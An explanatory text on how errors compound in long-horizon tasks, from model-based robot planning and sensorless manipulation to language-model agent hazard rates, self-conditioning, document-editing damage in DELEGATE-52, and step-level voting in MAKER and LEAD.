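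Two details weaken the results as evidence about agents without feedback. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real environment. This is common in the field, but a designer who has only recordings couldn't do it. Adapting during use may also have contributed less than the slot machine example suggests. Without its memory, the agent's D4RL average fell only to 75.8 and its NeoRL average rose slightly, but in AntMaze it almost stopped scoring.

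For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the penalty back. The penalty seems right for the tunnel robot too. The robot drives the tunnel once and gets no reward signal on the way, so if it took a risk that went badly, it would suffer the full harm and learn nothing from it.

### How fast rollouts go wrong

Accuracy over a few steps is a poor guide to accuracy over many. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on simple deterministic simulations, such as a rolling body or a pendulum, in which the model receives the full state. Each model was given ten true steps and predicted the next 90. MoSim, which learns equations for how the state changes, was by far the most precise on several physics tasks. On a rotating body, its mean squared error was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.0012 for the next best model. But when the researchers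 extended the rollouts, MoSim's error grew exponentially, while the error of the other three changed much less. In terms of the Lipschitz bound, MoSim's ε was tiny but was multiplied at each step. Li and colleagues note that MoSim predicts each state only from the one before, which gives it little chance to correct its errors.

Prediction errors for a spinning body shrank over long rollouts. The body eventually comes to rest, so even a model that mispredicts the spin can predict the right final state.

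Rao and colleagues measured compounding separately from ordinary prediction error. They divided a model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it receives the true past states, so a ratio of 1 means that feeding predictions back adds no error. After 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, the ratio reached about 2.4 for a standard drone model and about 1.4 for their own model, SkyJEPA. SkyJEPA predicts a compressed description of the drone's motion instead of its full state, and a second network converts that description into positions and angles.

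| | Mean position error without new observations | Mean error in the drone's orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Compressed description, ordinary second network | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Compressed description, second network with built-in physics | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Most of the gain comes from the built-in physics. The second network predicts only corrections to the drone's acceleration. Ordinary equations of motion then turn acceleration into speed and position, so the model no longer has to learn those equations from data. Rao and colleagues did not combine the same equations with the standard model, so it is unclear how much the compressed description adds beyond the physics.

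In real outdoor flights, the drone planned 15 steps ahead, executed one action and observed again. On five test courses, its average position error was 0.24 to 0.45 m with SkyJEPA and 0.39 to 0.61 m with the standard model. The models' errors differed by less than a factor of two in flight, compared with a factor of six in blind prediction. The two tests are not directly comparable, but frequent observation appears to hide much of a model's weakness, and a designer who tests a model only in closed loop could easily miss it.

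Schäfer and colleagues asked which errors compound. They suspected that learned models predict motion kinematically, continuing familiar patterns of position and speed without accounting for forces such as friction. To test this, they took a published model of a simulated two-legged walker and varied the floor's friction from slippery to very rough. On the slipperiest floors, the simulated walker's gait collapsed and its reward fell from about 650 to 200. They then measured how far each next state departed from a simple continuation of the current motion. This departure changed with friction in the simulator but stayed the same, within the margin of error, in the model's rollouts.

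The model had to infer the friction from only five observations, less than one full stride, so it may not have had enough evidence. The result also covers just one walker and one family of models. If it holds more widely, extra training on ordinary floors would make the model's predictions look better without preparing it for slippery floors.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a policy on imagined rollouts of 64 steps instead of the usual 15, and its reward dropped from about 955 to 400. They do not claim that the model's insensitivity to friction caused the drop. The result may differ from NEUBAY's because NEUBAY stops rollouts when the networks' predictions disagree, while these rollouts ran to a fixed length.

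### When the networks agree and are wrong

The penalty and the cut-off both use disagreement as a stand-in for error. On one D4RL dataset, Ni and colleagues found that predictions with more disagreement usually had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But a high rank correlation doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that actual errors are, on average, as large as the estimates imply. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too small. That would matter little if a planner only compared the risk of two steps, but a planner that weighs risk against reward would apply a tenth of the right penalty and send the robot through the puddle.

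In MOPO's formula, λ has to convert disagreement into lost reward. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the datasets on which a penalty helped most each needed a different λ, even after the researchers divided disagreement by its average for the dataset. A designer therefore could not have found one value and reused it across them. These differences are only indirect evidence that ensembles are poorly calibrated, because a penalty also affects training in other ways.

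Networks trained on the same data can also share an error, which is a more basic problem. Suppose five networks have learned only from dry floors. For one wheel command on a wet floor, they predict movements of 24.8, 24.9, 25.0, 25.1 and 25.2 cm, but the robot moves 18 cm. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.14 cm, while their mean error is 7 cm, about 50 times as large. Adding 95 more networks would not help if they had learned the same thing. If Schäfer and colleagues are right about friction, the input contains nothing that would make the networks' predictions differ, and a pessimistic planner would be as confident on the wet floor as on the dry one.

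### Reducing uncertainty without sensing

Pessimism keeps the robot away from uncertain places but doesn't reduce the uncertainty it already has. Some plans can reduce that uncertainty without any observations. Conformant planning is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state the agent might be in, without the agent observing anything.

Suppose the tunnel ends in a solid buffer, which the robot estimates is 30 m away, give or take 2 m. If the robot can safely push against the buffer, it can drive forward 32 m and end up against it from any starting point in that range. This removes all its earlier position error without any measurement, because the buffer always stops it at the same place.

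Even without sensors, uncertainty can shrink when motion gives way to the surfaces it meets, as when an object slides along a wall. *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, remarks that this seems absurd at first, because one would expect uncertainty only to grow. In the textbook's example, an L-shaped Allen wrench lies in a tray, and tilting the tray a few times brings the wrench into a known orientation.

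*An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) shows how a robot can orient an object by tilting a tray, without sensing the object's position. When the tray tilts, the object slides into walls and corners, and several starting positions can lead to the same resting position. As a simplified example, suppose a wrench can lie in four positions, A, B, C and D. Tilting the tray to the left moves the wrench from A or B to A, and from C or D to C. Tilting it forward then moves the wrench from A or C to B. After two tilts the wrench is in position B, wherever it started. The robot can use the same tilts every time because the effect of the walls depends on the object's position. Erdmann and Mason describe such plans as making decisions mechanically instead of by sensing the environment.

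They wrote a program that finds these sequences from a simple model of sliding, and ran the sequences on a tray attached to an industrial robot arm. They report that "sometimes the programs work". The planner needs to predict only where the object comes to rest, so a moderate error in the assumed friction may make no difference. But if the object sticks halfway, the robot continues as if it had reached the predicted orientation.

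The method also needs a suitable object and surroundings. Erdmann and Mason found that only some objects have a sequence of tilts that fully determines their orientation, and a robot in an open field has no buffer to drive into. Planning need not take much computation. In *Mechanical Parts Orienting*, Erdmann, Mason and Vanecek (1993) plan tilts of a table that reduce the uncertainty about a flat-faced solid's orientation as far as they can. Doubling the number of faces roughly doubles the number of tilts and increases the planning time about eightfold.

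A planner that searches a learned model for such plans must also guard against exploiting the model's errors. Li and colleagues suggest that some of their models gradually lose information during a long rollout and fall back on predicting typical behaviour. If so, rollouts from different starting points could converge in the model even though nothing in the real tunnel would bring the robot to the same place. The planner might then choose that plan because the robot seems certain to end up in the right place.

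## How language-model agents lose accuracy over long runs

A robot's position error has a size, and it can shrink as well as grow. Many errors by a language-model agent are all or nothing. When the file-editing agent splits the ledger, it either copies a reimbursement into the right file or loses it. For errors like these, the simplest question is how long a run lasts before the first mistake. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself t times:

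S(t) = pᵗ

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

When each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, half of all runs are still successful after 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps at p = 0.999. The number of steps an agent can take falls quickly as the user demands more reliability. At p = 0.99, it can take 22 steps if 80% of runs must succeed, but only one if 99% must.

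Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small improvements can be worth more than they look. On a test of single questions, going from 99% to 99.9% seems hardly worth the cost, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. The same reasoning can support a gloomier view. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in slides for a 2023 debate, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes text one piece at a time, each based on what it has already written.)

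The formula holds only if p stays the same throughout the run, regardless of earlier steps, and the agent never recovers from an error, so a single error ruins the run. If an agent with p = 0.99 repaired nine out of ten errors before they did any harm, it would last as long as an agent with p = 0.999 that repaired none. If an agent's accuracy fell during the run, it would fail sooner than the formula predicts.

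### A half-life for AI agents

The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. Under the formula, it is always 1 − p. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that real agents also have a roughly constant hazard rate, using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert would take.

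If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes a day's work half the time finishes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise. He proposed that the pattern arises because long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence and agents fail if they get any one wrong.

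In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

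Later figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit a constant hazard rate much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

These estimates come from METR's original suite of 170 tasks, only 14 of which took eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a strong model's 50% horizon is uncertain, so the ratio for this one model could be partly noise. METR (2026) has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length.

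### Claims that the hazard declines

Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ c)ᵏ)

Here c sets the overall time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1 (as it does for a part that wears out), and falls with time if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

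Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for people, with estimates of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear connection with capability. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

The shape matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the Weibull formula gives these values:

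| Shape k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 22% |

An agent with a declining hazard does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Nobody can do a task in 0.04 seconds, and no data constrain the curve there. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, even though much useful work needs at least 99% reliability. Collecting enough data to choose between the curves would be expensive. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

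Ord expected an unusually low k for Claude Opus 4.5 because its 80% horizon was so short compared with its 50% horizon, but the estimate was close to those for other models, which puzzled him.

### Why a horizon curve cannot settle the question

Hamilton notes that tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder, so METR's data cannot separate length from difficulty. Even if hard and easy tasks came in every length, pooling them could make agents appear to become more reliable as a run goes on. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step on hard tasks and a 1% chance on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. At the first step, 5.5% of all runs fail. After 20 steps, only 12% of the runs on hard tasks survive, compared with 82% on easy ones. Because the survivors are mostly easy runs, the pooled hazard (the share of surviving runs that fail at the next step) has dropped to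 2.2%, even though the hazard for each individual run is unchanged.

Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao's preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) works out its extent. If the 80% horizon on METR's log-logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks on which the hazard rises. The curve sets a lower limit on k within a task but no upper limit.

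The ratio of 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 rules out one constant hazard shared by all tasks, but it is compatible with a constant hazard on each task if some tasks are much harder than others.

Running the same tasks again can supply the missing information. Suppose the agent's chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−Z·R(t)), where Z is the task's difficulty and R(t) is the risk that builds up over its length. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is exp(−2Z·R(t)), the same as for one run with twice the risk. To carry twice the risk, a task must be twice as long if the hazard is constant, but less than twice as long if the hazard rises, because the later minutes are more dangerous. With a Weibull curve, the length must grow by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 1.4 for k = 2 and 3.2 for k = 0.6.

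Suppose a tester gives an agent many one-hour tasks, each twice, and the agent succeeds both times on 40% of them. The tester then finds the task length at which a single run succeeds 40% of the time. A length of two hours points to a constant hazard, 1.4 hours to a hazard that rises within a task, and 3.2 hours to one that falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published records, which list about 41,600 runs in an older release and 24,000 in a newer one. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, defined as a 95% confidence interval entirely on that side. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models all indicated a rising hazard. The evidence was weaker in the newer release. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising hazard, and a separate analysis limited to tasks that people had been timed on found it in none of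 ten models.

The evidence for a rising hazard depends on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. Runs may agree because they share a technical fault, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce this risk, but faults could persist across batches. The method also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person, the test will give the same result even if the hazard stays constant within every run. Zhao, the sole author, reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that Zhao checked it. The paper's negative conclusion about horizon curves is better supported, because the two-difficulty example above shows why a falling curve proves little.

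### Measuring accuracy inside a run

Scoring every step can reveal changes that a final pass or fail hides. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, and reports both a constant-hazard law and an accelerating hazard. These claims conflict, so it matters what each one measures.

The law is again pᵗ, with a separate p for each combination of model and task. In 28 of 36 combinations, it fitted better than the only two alternatives tested, a sudden threshold and a straight line. The straight line implies a hazard that rises in one particular way, and Mittal did not fit a flexible curve such as the Weibull, whose hazard can rise or fall at different rates. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the hazard is constant.

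Some results clearly depart from the law. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes by using a tool to inspect each node and find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an eight-node chain in 87% of runs. The law predicts 76% for a chain twice as long, the square of 87%, but the model succeeded in only 13% of runs at 16 nodes. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7% at four nodes to 33% at 16. Every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per setting, so chance could explain small differences but hardly the gap between 76% and 13%.

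The claim of acceleration comes from the accuracy of individual steps, which averaged 58% in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third. A hazard rate counts only runs that have not failed yet, and Mittal does not state that this average excludes steps after an earlier error. If it includes them, it could fall even with a constant hazard. For example, if each run has a constant 10% hazard and gets every step wrong after its first error, the share of correct steps falls from 90% at step 1 to 35% at step 10. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so something like this may have happened.

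The paper's projections also do not follow from its stated average of p = 0.61. At that value, the law gives a 2% success rate for eight-step runs, but Mittal projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100. No single value of p gives both figures. Averaging over models and tasks with very different values of p could, but the projections would then describe a mixture and be of little use for predicting any one agent's success.

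### When errors in the context cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues separated these effects with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A model that adds correctly to a wrong total has made no new error, so the researchers scored each update separately from the total to distinguish per-step error from accumulated error.

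The first experiments tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller models lacked.

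The accuracy of individual updates fell as the conversation went on. The models might have had trouble with long inputs of any kind, or they might have been influenced by their own earlier mistakes, which stayed in the conversation. To test which explanation was right, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that were wrong at a chosen rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

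Both effects occurred. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text will continue, and a record full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. The braking car in the first section had a similar problem, because it used its own last action as a guide to the next one.

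Model size helped with only one of the two effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers added errors to it.

Self-conditioning lowers an agent's accuracy only after the first error, because until then the record contains no errors to copy. It therefore cannot explain why so few runs reached turn 15 without a mistake. After an error, the agent becomes less accurate just when an accurate step might correct the mistake, so the assumption that agents never recover may be closer to the truth than it first seems. In tasks that tolerate some mistakes, self-conditioning can turn an occasional error into a string of them.

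### Models that reason before answering

Thinking models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. When Sinha and colleagues tested thinking versions of the Qwen3 models with the same edited records, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The system also deletes the written reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn depends less on the previous ones. The researchers read the reasoning and found no references to the models' earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate when the record contained errors, so written reasoning alone was not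 enough. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem either.

Removing the earlier conversation did help the ordinary models, which seems to conflict with another of Mittal's results. When Mittal kept only recent turns and a carried-over summary of the state, success fell *faster* with length than with the full record. The results may differ because of what the agent needs to remember. A running total is one number, while some of Mittal's tasks involve several account balances. Deleting the record removes old mistakes but can also remove correct information the agent still needs.

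The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do within a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tried managed more than six. With reasoning, the differences were large:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

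If the formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. But a model can add the numbers in groups and combine the results instead of adding them one after another, so this is a less demanding test of long sequences than it appears. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for longer work. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

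### Damage to documents

The ledger task from the first section is part of DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues built from real documents in 52 professional fields, including crystallography, music notation and recipes. The main documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and come with other files on the same subject that are irrelevant to the edits. The researchers tested 19 models over 20 interactions per document, consisting of ten edits, each followed by its inverse.

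A program for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not affect it. A model could have got a perfect score by ignoring every instruction, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one severe loss |
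|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, equivalent to a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction. However, about 80% of the damage came from severe losses, in which a document's score dropped by at least ten points in a single pair of edits. In other rounds the same models restored the document almost perfectly, so a user who checked one or two edits at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

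GPT 5.4 had a severe loss during the first pair of edits in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had held, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a severe loss among runs that have not yet had one, averaged about 10% per pair of edits over the next four pairs and 5% over the last five. These figures pool 52 fields of very different difficulty, so the rate may have fallen because the hardest documents failed early.

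Damage also slowed in longer tests. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits. With GPT 5.4, about 73% of the content was left after 20 interactions. If the loss had continued at that rate, 21% would have been left after 100, but 59% remained. The model still made new errors on edits it had already done many times.

Short tests poorly predicted results on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly equal scores after two interactions but finished almost 16 points apart. Models also lost more accuracy on longer documents. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. The loss depended on the field too. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python programs with practically no loss, but the best model kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

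Every edit began in a new session, so the errors carried over through the document itself, not through self-conditioning on an old conversation. Clearing an agent's history therefore gives little protection when its earlier work is also its next input. The errors also become harder to detect as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice from the length of the file, while the strongest models mostly altered content without removing it.

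When the researchers gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the models lost about six more points on average than they did without tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later statement about the study, cautions that this basic set-up does not represent commercial products, which can add checking routines, specialised tools and human oversight. The statement gives no measurements of how much these reduce the damage.

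Microsoft also points out that the score does not measure whether the model completed the requested task or whether the user was satisfied. Someone who asks for the ledger in euros may be happy with the result and never want it converted back, but a wrong amount harms anyone who relies on it, even if the rest of the conversion succeeded. The score is best read as a measure of how well an agent preserves content that nobody asked it to change.

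The 25% figure can also go out of date quickly, because models are improving fast. GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5, while the tested version of GPT 4o, which was 16 months older, scored 14.7.

### Runs that derail

In DELEGATE-52 the user decides what happens next. An agent that makes its own decisions can also lose track of its task. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025, put language models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The agent had simple tasks, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then go off on a tangent and rarely recover. The failures had no clear connection with when the model reached its input limit, so a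 shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

This is evidence against the idea that agents decline gradually through many small losses, as the robot did in the tunnel. It is less of a problem for pᵗ, which is a smooth average over many runs that each go well until they suddenly fail. But pᵗ is calculated as if every error were equally fatal. In a business that runs for months, most errors cost a little money, and a few change how the agent interprets everything that follows. A designer would need to know how often that second kind occurs, which average accuracy per step does not measure.

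The kinds of failure can also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way and classified the failures with a language model, whose judgements they had first compared with people's on 40 runs. Errors in planning, and lapses such as forgetting a constraint in the instructions, became dominant as tasks grew longer. Agents broke down at different lengths in different domains. A simulated robot might reliably move one block but fail completely when a task needed three moves in a row, while agents on websites coped well with the same number of steps.

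Measuring p on short tasks may therefore miss the failures that occur on long ones. An agent has little chance to forget its instructions in a three-step task, so a high score there is almost no evidence that it will still be following them at step 200. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Until one can, the safest way to estimate reliability on a 200-step task is to run tasks of about that length, several times each.

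## Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each

The chance of a faultless run falls as pᵗ, so a long task requires a very low error rate at each step. Voting can lower that rate without a better model. The designer asks the model for the same step several times and uses the answer that most of the samples agree on. This needs no outside feedback because the designer only compares the samples with one another, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

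### A race between answers

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this principle. It makes separate model calls for every step. Each call receives the instructions and the current state of the task, then returns one action and the resulting state. The calls for the next step receive that state but none of the earlier reasoning. At each step, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards responses that are unusually long or in the wrong format.

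To see how often the right answer wins, suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with m wrong votes and m + k right ones. Its probability is pᵐ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The rival wins this mirror image, which has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever m is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio gives the overall odds, and the right answer wins with probability

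1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 0.9 chance of being correct, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote multiplies the odds of choosing correctly by nine. If the chance is only 0.4, the same change multiplies the odds by two thirds, so requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely.

| Required lead k | p = 0.9: chance of a million steps without error | p = 0.4: chance of getting one step right |
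|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 40% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 23% |
| 6 | 15% | 8% |
| 7 | 81% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 3.8% |

The required lead, k, grows slowly with the length of the task. With p = 0.9, a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Each step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes on average, which is ten for p = 0.9 and k = 8.

The formula assumes only one possible wrong answer. When there are several, voting can still work with p below one half, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. For example, if 40% of the votes are right and the rest divide equally among three wrong answers, the right answer still tends to get the most votes.

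Voting also explains why MAKER handles only one step per call. If each step is right with probability p = 0.9, a response covering 100 steps would be entirely right about once in 38,000 attempts, so getting matching votes would take a very long time.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

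MAKER made all the moves for 20 disks without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, with k = 3. That required at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives such a run a 99.9% chance of success, while a run with a single call per step would have practically none.

The researchers chose the model by its expected cost, roughly

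c·s·k ÷ (v·(2p − 1))

where c is the price of a call, s the number of steps and v the share of responses that MAKER doesn't discard. They estimate that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. A reasoning model that never made a mistake would still have been dearer, because its higher price applies to every one of the million steps.

MAKER discarded any response longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten responses beyond 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but discarding both long and badly formatted responses reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, the whole run should have contained at most one or two such steps. The researchers found many more when they kept long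 responses and repaired bad formatting instead of rejecting it.

A smaller test had run the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step failed in both runs. This suggested that errors were independent, but at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal rare shared ones.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of sampling. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some responses read a list from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these responses chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions. MAKER counted them as different answers, which probably helped the right answer win.

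### What the designer has to supply

MAKER's success depends on three things that the designer provided before the run.

The prompt contains the whole plan, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model has to apply this rule but doesn't have to discover it. The designer also defined each step as a single move. The state is small enough to pass on completely, since the next call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move.

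Sorting ledger entries into expense categories could meet these conditions. Each call would receive one entry and the list of categories, and return the entry with its category. Voting on rewrites of the treasurer's report would be harder, because two good versions of a paragraph almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model could also make mistakes.

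In another version of the method, models also propose and vote on how to divide the task. With enough votes, this version solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to divide up multiplication, so this is only a small step towards handling tasks for which nobody has supplied a plan.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

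The voting formula uses the same value of p for every step, but accuracy can vary between steps. Suppose a model is practically perfect on 99 steps and has p = 0.4 on the hundredth. Its average accuracy is 99.4%, yet with k = 8 and a single rival answer it would complete the task less than 4% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The models again received the strategy in the prompt. They made hardly any errors on most steps, but on a few steps OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and GPT-5.2 was wrong that often at n = 15. But on Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's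 error rate did not exceed 8% on any step.

The models usually chose a legal move and then copied the board incorrectly. In a long block of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one and GPT-5.2 to add a blue one. The next call received only this faulty board, so it could not recover the missing checker. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

The experiments compared single calls, voting with a lead of three, and the paper's own method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), over 50 runs per setting. The Qwen model is Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

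| Model | Puzzle size n | One call per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
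| Qwen | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle of size 14 or 16 and none of size 15. Length cannot explain this, since size 16 takes more moves than size 15. The results fit the voting formula if size 15 has at least one step where the right answer is in the minority and the other two sizes have none. Testing only size 14 would not have revealed the failure at size 15.

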